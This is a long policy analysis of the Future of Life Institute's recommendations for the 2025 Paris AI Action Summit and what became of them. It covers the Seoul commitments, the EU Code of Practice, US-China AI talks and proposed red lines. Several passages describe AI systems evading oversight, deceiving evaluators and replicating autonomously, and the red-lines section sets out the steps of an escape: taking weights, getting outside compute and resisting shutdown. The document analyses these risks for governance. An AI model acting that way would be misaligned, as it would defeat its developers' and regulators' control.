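# The Future of Life Institute's Recommendations for the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit and Its Criticism of the Outcome

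## The AI summits before Paris and the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2024 it sent recommendations to the French government, host of the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It sent a final version on 6 February. FLI wanted the governments in Paris to agree on how severe the risks of AI are, set up a framework for governing AI internationally and commit to new safety standards. The summit instead produced a "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" (the Paris statement, which the press often calls a declaration). Its six priorities, in the copy from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, include wider access to AI, sustainability and international cooperation.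 It contains almost nothing on catastrophic risk, meaning very large-scale harm, such as mass-casualty weapons made with AI help or humans losing control of AI systems. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Max Tegmark, then FLI's president, dismissed the text as "appeasing words that lack substance". Euronews (2025) also quoted him calling it a step backwards for international and technical collaboration.

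That verdict compares Paris with two earlier summits, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. Whether it is fair depends on what governments and companies promised there. Some of those promises were more specific, and others much looser, than one might think from the dispute over Paris.

### The institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2014, according to its *Our history*. In 2017 it organised a conference at Asilomar in California, which produced the Asilomar AI Principles, one of the earliest sets of principles for governing AI. It is best known for its open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months in the largest and riskiest AI experiments. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no pause followed. The letter also said that governments should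 step in if a pause did not come quickly. FLI quoted that line to the British government later in 2023, in *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), where it also thanked the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, for convening the first AI summit.

FLI drafted a declaration for the Bletchley summit that went far beyond a joint statement of concern. Under it, governments would meet every six months, set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, require independent audits before developers released potentially dangerous systems, and appoint a working group to design a new global agency for AI. FLI also favoured licences for large training runs. It attended the summit as one of a selected group of civil society organisations, and the organisers invited it again to Seoul.

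Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, signed both of the Future of Life Institute's letters to President Emmanuel Macron, *FLI Interim Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2024) and *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025). Aguirre was then executive director. He is now president and chief executive, and Tegmark is chair, according to FLI's *Our people*. Imane Bello led the institute's work on the summits. All three speak for an advocacy group, and in both letters FLI gives itself and its partners much of the credit for the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI in the AI Act of 2024. General-purpose AI can do many different tasks, and includes the large language models behind chatbots and agents. Because FLI is an advocate and claims credit for policy, its account of what the earlier summits achieved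 needs checking against the texts that governments and companies agreed.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, France and India, took part in the British summit, along with the European Union. They agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which deals mainly with "frontier" AI. The signatories used this term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and for some narrower systems that could do comparable harm. They saw substantial risks from deliberate misuse, and from unintended problems in controlling such systems and keeping them in line with what people want. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not.

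The governments' description of the risks was therefore close to what FLI had asked for, as its own draft had referred to "potentially catastrophic consequences". Their remedies were further from its requests. The governments set a two-part agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing risk-based policies in their own countries, and added that approaches might differ with national circumstances. They did not agree to audits, thresholds or an agency. Even the first summit was not only about catastrophic risk, since the governments also endorsed "pro-innovation" regulation and called fairness, privacy and the mitigation of bias "critically important".

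Some of the work begun in this period continued after the meeting. The participating countries agreed to support an international scientific report, and governments began to set up AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced AI models, study their risks and develop guidance on them. The British government announced at Bletchley that it would take part in testing frontier models before and after their release. In November 2024 an international network of these institutes met for the first time in San Francisco, and its members agreed to work together on research, testing and guidance and to share information and tools. Days after the Paris summit, the British institute became the AI Security Institute, as Laura Caroli noted in *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

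### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit matters more for the later dispute because companies and ministers each made a set of promises there, with the coming summit in France as the deadline.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu.ai from China. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the time of the French summit, according to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A safety framework explains which risks a company tests for, which levels of risk it considers intolerable and what it will do when a model reaches them.

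Under the commitments, a company assesses the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and it monitors how close its models come to them. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds and sets out a procedure to follow if the safeguards fail. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the thresholds, it will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

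That last clause is strong, but the signatories kept considerable discretion. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and governments contribute "as appropriate". A company may withhold commercially sensitive details if disclosure would harm it out of proportion to the public benefit, and it may change its approach if it explains the change publicly. *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025) calls the result a non-binding minimum standard, which seems about right. Several developers had been publishing such policies since September 2023, before the Seoul summit, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Seoul added a common list of contents, a deadline and more companies, and another four joined later.

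A risk threshold is the level at which a risk from a model counts as severe or intolerable unless someone reduces it. Older industries express such levels as probabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a post on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives an example from American aviation, where a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for frontier AI, because the technology keeps changing, has little history of accidents and serves too many purposes. Developers therefore often use capability thresholds, which call for extra safeguards if a model can do something dangerous, such as give real help with a biological weapon. Such a threshold is easier to test than a probability, but someone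 still has to decide how much danger is acceptable, which is a value judgement.

On the second day in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU issued a statement on the same subject, which the Australian government published with the summit's other official texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They described two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. A model could meaningfully help non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, or it could be able or inclined to evade human oversight, by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission. The ministers said they planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds for severe risk and define these capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals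 for consideration" before the summit in France.

Much of the later charge that Paris broke with its predecessors rests on this passage. In the week before the Paris summit, Transformer, a news outlet on AI policy, obtained a draft of the Paris statement. Its article *Leaked* compared the draft with the Seoul wording. The draft contained no thresholds and no plan for developing any. The comparison is fair, because the ministers in Seoul had named the subject and the deadline, and both France and India, the co-chairs in Paris, had joined their statement. The United States and the United Kingdom had also joined, while China had sent representatives but had not joined.

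But the promise was weak, because ministers stated only a plan and an ambition to develop proposals, not agreed limits, and gave nobody in particular the job of writing them. The British government made it sound firmer in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the last day of the summit, which said countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". A summit that dropped the matter would disappoint that expectation but breach no obligation. In Paris, the British institute and the OECD did convene experts to discuss thresholds, including representatives of Google DeepMind, Meta and the nuclear and aviation industries. The session left open how to measure thresholds and what should happen when a model crosses one.

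In FLI's *Statement in the run-up to the Seoul AI Safety Summit*, published the day before the summit, Bello (2024) asked for jointly developed risk thresholds and credible external evaluations of advanced models. The ministers' text has passages on both. Bello already knew which documents the governments expected to adopt, so the overlap is evidence that FLI and the governments agreed, but hardly evidence that FLI influenced the text. That agreement explains why FLI treated Seoul as a foundation to build on.

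The Seoul summit also widened the agenda beyond safety. In their declaration, the leaders of ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and the ministers gave each of the three a chapter in their statement. The official name, the AI Seoul Summit, dropped the word "safety". Part of the widening that critics would blame on the French had therefore begun nine months before Paris, with the consent of the same governments.

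### The scientific report of January 2025

The report that governments had agreed to support at Bletchley appeared in an interim version in time for Seoul and in full in January 2025, shortly before Paris. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chaired the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), to which 96 experts contributed. The OECD, the EU, the United Nations and thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of its advisory panel. FLI described the report as "backed by" these governments and organisations. They did back the process, but the experts had full discretion over the content and recommended no policies. A disclaimer states that the report does not represent the views of any supporting government.

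Bengio and his colleagues asked what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and what techniques exist to reduce them. They sorted the risks into three groups. Malicious use covers fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable answers, bias and loss of control. Systemic risks arise from wide deployment and include effects on jobs, the environment, privacy and copyright, as well as the concentration of research in a few countries and dependence on a handful of companies. The list is broad enough that supporters of the French agenda could have drawn on it as easily as FLI did.

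The International AI Safety Report gives the standard definition of loss of control, FLI's chief worry, as a hypothetical future in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The experts finished writing in early December 2024 and reported a broad consensus that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for it. They disagreed widely about the following several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but considered it worth attention because the harm could be so great. They had also seen modest advances in abilities that loss of control would probably require, such as using computers autonomously and evading human oversight. In a note on developments after the deadline, Bengio added that early results from o3, a new OpenAI model,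 suggested that progress might stay fast or even accelerate.

The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early, they may choose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for proof, it may come too late. FLI leaned towards acting early, and the report gave some support to that position without settling the question. The French government could hardly claim to be unaware of the risks. Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI, wrote a joint foreword with her British counterpart, Peter Kyle, in which they promised that the report would lay "the foundation for important discussions" in Paris and declared, "There will be no adoption of this technology without safety". More than 100 experts advised on a later report in the series, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

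### A different kind of summit

France's changes to the format were visible well before the summit opened. The first was the new name, which the leaders in Seoul had already used in their declaration of May 2024. Caroli read the change from "safety" to "action" as a move towards the adoption of AI, in keeping with Macron's wish to convey optimism and opportunity. The French foreign ministry presented it as continuity, stating in France Diplomatie's *AI Action Summit* (2025) that the event would build on the advances made at Bletchley and Seoul. The ministry's listed objectives were wide access to safe and reliable AI, AI that does less harm to the environment, and effective and inclusive global governance.

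The organisers divided the programme into five tracks: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, which had been the whole subject of the first summit's title, was now part of the trust track. *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*, a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, describes that track's purpose as consolidating mechanisms for building trust on the basis of "an objective scientific consensus on safety and security issues". This wording leaves room for Bengio's report and for much of what FLI wanted to discuss, but it makes safety a means to trust, and safety now had to compete with several other topics for the leaders' time.

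The summit's larger size changed it at least as much. The British had capped attendance at 100 people from about 30 countries, mostly those with advanced AI industries. Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, with around 100 side events, a scientific conference, a cultural weekend and a business day. Caroli judged that this made consensus much harder to reach but served France's aim of attracting investment. Macron's government announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, by Bello and others, takes a related view of the earlier meetings, crediting their first results to their unusual format, regular schedule and ability to secure concrete commitments from governments and companies.

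By the end of January 2025, FLI had little reason to expect a repeat in Paris. Ten days before the summit, Bello published a list of likely results that included a foundation to supply developing countries with open-source AI tools, 35 projects to demonstrate the uses of AI in fields such as health care, an agreement on the environment, and the presentation of the scientific report. The list did not include the proposals on risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to have ready by then.

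## What the institute asked for, and what became of each request

The final version of the Future of Life Institute's recommendations reached the French government four days before the summit opened. Much of what FLI asked of the hosts takes longer than that to arrange, such as a joint test of an AI model by two countries, or company safety frameworks submitted "well ahead of the Summit". If FLI influenced the programme at all, it was probably through the almost identical interim version of 26 November 2024.

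In both papers, FLI grouped its three aims under headings taken from Macron. Under "science", it wanted the common understanding of risk to focus on loss of control and the tools to reduce it. Under "solutions", it wanted the public sector to lead the international framework, and the summit to remain the forum where all major governments, including China, discuss AI safety. Under "standards", it mainly had general-purpose AI in mind.

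The February version keeps all of FLI's November requests, nearly word for word, and adds two. It asks governments to hold summits at regular intervals and to consider splitting them into two tracks, one on governing general-purpose AI and the other on wider public-interest uses. It also cites the International AI Safety Report, which had just come out, and mentions Chinese models "released last month", presumably meaning DeepSeek's R1, which had surprised American companies and investors.

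### Shared evidence

FLI proposed three additions to the programme. Independent experts would discuss how likely loss of control is and what could reduce the risk. The organisers would give a live demonstration of a dangerous capability, such as political persuasion during an election, so that all participants started from the same understanding. Safety institutes from two countries, perhaps Japan and the United Kingdom, would test one advanced model for one risk and present the results in Paris.

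The joint test would probably have taught governments the most. A demonstration shows that a model can do something under conditions the demonstrator chose, but not how often it would do so elsewhere. When two institutes test the same model and get different results, they learn that their methods do not measure the same thing, and a government needs to know that before it bases a rule on either method.

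Experts discussed loss of control in Paris, but away from the leaders. Caroli, writing for CSIS, placed these discussions at the side events and judged that safety had all but disappeared from the official documents. The computer scientist Alistair Knott, in his slides *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, also placed the detailed discussion of risk at side events, including a conference where Tegmark spoke. Neither mentions a live demonstration. Singapore and Japan came closest to the joint evaluation FLI had requested. During the summit, Singapore announced a joint testing report with Japan, for which several institutes had checked whether language models' safeguards hold up in ten languages. This was a real comparison across countries, but it did not cover the dangerous capabilities that most concerned FLI. Members of the institutes' network ran another joint exercise, on AI agents,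 later in 2025.

Governments had backed the preparation of the safety report, but the Paris statement does not mention it, as Knott pointed out. Bengio spent the week presenting its subject at side events. At a workshop of the safety institutes, speakers called the summit "a wasted opportunity" and complained that they should have heard more about the report. The speakers' own governments had helped to organise the summit or had attended it, so the criticism did not come only from advocacy groups. A second full edition of the report followed in 2026.

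### China and the United States

The Future of Life Institute argued that China should be involved because no solution can be shared unless both leading AI powers accept it. It said that governments elsewhere know American research fairly well but know little about Chinese research, and that unsafe systems from a country nobody engages with would affect the whole world. It asked the French to reserve part of the ministerial session for Chinese participants to present their research and practices. It asked China to tell other governments about its planned AI safety oversight system, its registry of algorithms and its security reviews. In nearly the same words, it asked China and the United States each to enter an open dialogue with the other participants, including its rival.

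Tegmark explained the reasoning behind this at the side conference where, by Knott's account, he called the race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) a "suicide race". He argued that nobody knows how to control such a system, so whichever country built it first would lose along with everyone else. Each government therefore has a selfish reason to regulate at home first and then agree on rules with the other. The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on trust or goodwill between the two countries, but it works only if both governments believe that the winner could not control what it had built. A government that expects to keep control, or thinks such systems are far off, still has reason to race.

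China sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, to Paris and signed the statement. It also presented a new body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as its answer to calls for a Chinese safety institute, although CSIS cautioned that it does not work in quite the same way as the American and British institutes. The association invited Tegmark and others who favour cooperation with the United States to its own side event. This was less than the slot in front of ministers that FLI had asked for, but it included much of the content FLI wanted, such as a talk on Chinese AI law. The dialogue with Washington did not follow. In his speech, the American vice president, JD Vance, ruled out working with authoritarian regimes that use AI for censorship and surveillance, a hint at China.

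American and Chinese officials had already met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Contacts resumed under Donald Trump in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the first session took place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September.

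That visit produced a formal dialogue on "risks and benefits related to AI" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the two together in seventh place, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta. The White House announced the same measures using its preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". It said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese list uses only "AI". Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. The analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* saw no major breakthrough, but valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

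By November the agenda was more specific. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected the next session, in Shenzhen, to cover sharing testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. He told CNBC that competition would not affect the agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week, the US further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work. The two leaders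 expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

FLI has therefore got something close to the dialogue it wanted. The talks cover incident alerts and shared test methods, which both bear on loss of control, one of FLI's concerns. But the two governments arranged the talks between themselves, at least nineteen months after Paris, and other countries are not included. FLI had hoped that China and all the other countries would discuss AI safety at the summits. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the summits or FLI led to these talks.

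### From voluntary promises to law

The Seoul commitments were voluntary, and FLI wanted to make them binding in stages. First, France would collect the companies' safety frameworks before the summit and publish them for scrutiny. It would then persuade the leading companies to let independent third parties check whether their models were as safe as they claimed. The EU would write the commitments, along with the OECD's work on risk thresholds, into its Code of Practice, which explains how providers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the AI Act. Finally, countries outside the EU would put the same commitments into their own laws. FLI also asked the United States to monitor in the meantime whether its companies kept their commitments and to press those that did not.

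FLI wanted the Code to include the commitments in order to "level the playing field" and keep the rules from fragmenting across the world. When it separately asked the hosts to balance companies with officials, academics and civil society, it warned against "safety washing", in which a company talks about safety to improve its image without changing what it does. A company could also use a published safety framework this way unless somebody compares the text with its conduct, so publication should come with verification.

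The summit achieved part of the first stage. CSIS reported that many of the signatories had met the deadline, but none presented its framework at the summit, and the companies showed new products instead. METR's 2025 comparison covers twelve companies with published policies, out of twenty that had signed by then, so the number in February is very unlikely to have been higher. At the safety institutes' workshop, speakers said that the companies should have presented their safety processes "for critique from the broader community". The summit produced no collective commitment to independent verification.

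The EU went considerably further. Bengio was one of several independent chairs who led the drafting of its Code of Practice, so FLI overstated his role when it wrote that the Commission had appointed him "to pen" it. The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, and its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models, which the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. A company that signs this chapter must write a safety framework, give it to the EU's AI Office, and report serious incidents. It must also assess each model for four specified risks, including loss of control, and go ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. The chapter repeats much of what the companies promised in Seoul, including the duty to stop when safeguards are not enough.

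The Code includes most of what FLI asked for on verification. Companies must bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The public sees less than FLI wanted, because companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. Each company still sets its own levels of acceptable risk, though it must now justify them to a regulator.

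The Code remains voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign must show some other way of meeting its duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. Those duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to judge whether these powers change what companies do.

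Outside Europe, California came closest to meeting FLI's request. Its September 2025 law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but does not require independent audits. There has been more progress on this request than on FLI's others, but it is hard to say how much is due to FLI, because the AI Act already required a code, and drafting was under way, when FLI wrote to Macron.

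### Red lines

A red line is a behaviour or capability that governments agree to rule out. FLI gave two lists of them. Its passage on standards named three that it said contribute to loss of control: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, and deception. Its requests to the French hosts listed the same three plus cyberattacks and help with developing weapons. The lists are compatible, but the two additions cover harm that people do with AI, which a government would police differently, for instance by checking who uses a model.

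The five match a statement that Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio, agreed on in Beijing in March 2024. This is presumably the "emerging international consensus" that the Future of Life Institute wanted governments to codify. It was a consensus among some leading experts, and most of the work of turning a principle into a rule still had to be done.

A government would first have to define autonomous replication. A trained model is a set of files, and an agent with ordinary access to a computer can copy files. Agents also start more instances of themselves when a user gives them a task large enough to divide. The scientists worry about a longer sequence, in which a model gets its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtains computing power outside its developer's control, installs itself there and keeps running when people try to shut it down. In April 2025,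 the British institute built RepliBench, a set of tests based roughly on these steps.

The next choice is whether to ban the act of self-copying or self-improvement, or the ability to do it. The Beijing statement bans the ability: no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. A regulator can test for that ability before release, but a model can break the rule without ever having copied itself, and a developer might have to withhold a useful product. Banning only the act is easier to justify, but nobody would notice a breach until the copy was already running.

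The government then needs to set a numerical limit. Suppose that a model gets through each of the four steps half of the time, independently of the others. It would complete the whole sequence in one attempt out of sixteen, or about 6%. Over ten attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or about 48%. With a limit of 10%, the model passes if the rule counts single attempts and fails if the rule allows ten. Allowing multiple attempts seems the better guide, since a real escape has to succeed only once, but somebody then has to decide how many attempts are realistic. The result also depends on the tools, time and money that testers give the model, and on whether it behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. That last uncertainty is partly why the Beijing statement also rules out systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could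 cross one of the other lines.

FLI offered no definitions of this kind. *AI risk thresholds*, a proposal for the same summit from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, was more explicit about how to reach them. Governments would first adopt rough thresholds, such as a model's ability to replicate itself, improve its own code or help make biological agents, together with a limit on the computing power used in training. Experts would then refine these into measurable benchmarks where they could. CFG also wanted countries to agree on what words such as "deception" and "control" mean. It argued that imperfect thresholds protect the public better than none, and that regulators in radiology and food safety also rely on expert judgement where data are scarce. The argument is reasonable, but until the benchmarks exist, whoever runs the tests, usually the model's developer,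 decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.

Autonomous improvement would be even harder to define. Developers already use models as coding agents, as CFG noted, and some of the code these agents write goes into building the next model. A rule would have to specify how much of this work people must direct or check for it not to count as autonomous.

The governments in Paris adopted no red lines. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. A month later, FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. With less than a month of 2026 left, governments have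 announced no general agreement on red lines. The closest is the understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions, but it concerns a use of AI that is not among FLI's five.

### The remaining requests

Some of FLI's requests had little to do with catastrophic risk. It encouraged France to bring forward an independent foundation and a fund for small, specialised models in the public interest, and France launched such a foundation, Current AI, at the summit. The plan already existed, so FLI was supporting the hosts' agenda more than making a demand. FLI asked countries with emerging technology sectors to invest in their own safety researchers, protect critical systems against cyberattacks and keep datasets in local languages under the control of the communities concerned. It also wanted each of these countries' partnerships with an AI company to have a named person responsible for risk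 on both sides. It asked the safety institutes to share their models of possible threats, publish findings every quarter and create a global fund for safety research.

| Request | Result in Paris | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert session on loss of control | Discussion at side events | Scientific report continues, with a second edition in 2026 |
| Live demonstration of a dangerous capability | None reported | No established equivalent at the summits |
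| Joint model evaluation | Singapore and Japan announced a report on tests in ten languages | Institutes have run a further joint exercise |
| Place for China, and dialogue with the US | Vice premier attended; new safety body held its own event | Bilateral dialogue and incident channel agreed, details unclear |
| Safety frameworks published early | Many published, none presented | EU Code requires signatories to give them to the AI Office |
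| Independent verification | No collective commitment | Required by the EU Code, with exceptions |
| Seoul commitments made binding | No agreement | Largely reflected in the EU Code; partly in Californian law |
| Red lines | None | No general international agreement |

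## The Paris statement, the refusals to sign and the institute's criticism

The statement that governments signed in Paris on 11 February 2025 included almost none of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) requests. FLI criticised its omissions and also blamed it for the American and British refusals to sign.

### The text

The Paris statement is about 800 words long. Its signatories set six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is ethical, safe and trustworthy; innovation without market concentration; good effects on jobs and growth; sustainability; and better coordination of international governance. A footnote in the French presidency's copy, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), limits the statement to civil uses of AI, as at the earlier summits.

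The statement contains few measures. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya, founded a platform and incubator for public-interest AI to support projects on data, model development, auditing and computing power. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and recognised a need for a network of observatories on AI and jobs. Italy endorsed the statement but reserved its decision on joining the platform for lack of detail, according to an annex to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025).

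The Paris statement covers safety in one paragraph of about 70 words. The signatories say the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", the only place the word "risk" appears in the text, and to continue work on transparency.

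The wording hardly changed in the last days before the summit. The 30 January draft published by Transformer matches the final text, except that the French had left the number of participating countries blank. On 6 February, the date of FLI's final recommendations, all EU member states voted to endorse the statement. A copy circulated the next day, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), differs from the final text in one sentence, which mentions an effort to map existing areas of AI governance. Any objections that the US or UK raised during the summit are not reflected in the wording.

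### The signatories and the other results

Published counts of the signatories run from 57 to 62. The French presidency's list of 11 February has 58 country entries but includes Estonia twice, so the correct figure for that day is 57. *The Paris AI Summit*, by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, also gives 57. The copy from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia, so it has 58 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission.

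CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, and Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* gives the number of signatories as 62. These higher counts probably come from the French numbering, in which the European Commission is number 61 and the African Union Commission number 62. The French list continues to number 73 with organisations such as the OECD, the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face.

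Besides the French investment commitments, the summit brought pledges of €150 billion for AI from European companies and investors, to which the European Commission said it would add €50 billion. France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union led a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI. It had 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries, according to the French Ministry for the Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). Britain joined this coalition and backed a separate statement on cybersecurity.

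### The British and American reasons

The British government has given the same official reason for not signing each time. On 11 February the prime minister's spokesman said that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on "harder questions around national security". *Artificial Intelligence* (Vallance, 2025), a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question, used almost the same words two weeks later. So did another minister's letter to a member of the House of Lords in July (Twycross, 2025).

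None of these explanations identifies the questions the text avoided or gives an example of clearer wording. The questioner also asked Vallance whether the government would suggest amendments, but he mentioned none.

Other British remarks fit the official reason less well. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), in *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, reported that the minister responsible for AI spoke of "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with". That sounds like an objection to something in the text, not only to gaps in it. An unnamed person close to the government went further and suggested that the wording was "too restrictive", according to the Financial Times report reposted as Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. It is hard to see how a text could be both too restrictive and too vague, unless the speaker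 meant different passages.

The American government did not say exactly why it refused, as Davies, in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, noted. The nearest thing to a public explanation is the vice president's speech. According to the transcript, Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety. He made four points:

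- The United States would keep its AI technology the world's "gold standard" and be the partner of choice for other countries.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".
- AI must stay free of ideological bias, and nobody should turn American AI into a tool for censorship.
- The administration would pursue growth in AI that benefits workers.

Vance also argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead, and he warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology firms. He was referring to European laws on online content and data protection. These arguments explain why the administration disliked the EU's approach, but not why it refused to sign a non-binding statement.

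Reports on the negotiations give more specific reasons, mostly from unnamed sources. An official from a signatory country who was at the talks told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. According to a Times article that Storyfa reposted as *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, the Americans had pushed to remove wording about "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI. CSIS gives a similar account. These reports are plausible, since both adjectives are in the statement's title and international coordination is one of its six priorities.

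In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cites The Times for the claim that Washington wanted no mention of existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The final text mentions both the environment and the UN, so France satisfied at most one of the three demands. Leaving out existential risk may have been France's own choice. The draft written ten days after Donald Trump took office already omitted it, and Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for the French, had dismissed such risks as "science fiction".

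### The institute's criticism

Max Tegmark called the summit "a real belly-flop" and said it almost felt like an attempt to undo Bletchley. In the statement that Davies quotes, he also claimed that the weakness of the text "led countries not to sign". Olson, a columnist, reports that Tegmark thought the summit should at least have addressed the concerns in the International AI Safety Report. He also wanted it to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into requirements to run safety tests before releasing new systems and to share the results.

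According to CSIS, FLI called on countries not to sign the Paris statement, which it considered extremely vague and lacking in ambition. CSIS does not quote the appeal or say when FLI made it.

Across these statements, the institute argues that governments agreed at Bletchley and Seoul that advanced AI carries severe risks, and left work for Paris to finish. It says the Paris statement leaves that work out. In its view, signing such a weak text is worse than having no text, so governments should refuse to sign, and some refused because the text was weak.

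### The work left over from Seoul

The texts agreed at Bletchley and Seoul largely support the claim about the earlier summits. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the summit series aimed to strengthen the science of frontier risks, give companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks, and build cooperation on cross-border risks. Paris was the natural place to continue all three.

Some critics made the ministers' promise on risk thresholds sound firmer than it was. According to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, the Seoul summit had "secured commitments to develop concrete risk thresholds".

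A bigger problem for FLI's argument is that the consensus had weakened before the summit. Trump took office three weeks before it began, and his administration quickly rescinded earlier initiatives on AI safety, which it described as obstacles to innovation. Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he and many others had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. Paris was a step backwards from Seoul, as Tegmark said, but the United States had abandoned the earlier agenda before France asked it to sign anything. France can fairly be blamed for not trying to hold the remaining countries to that agenda, but probably not for losing American support.

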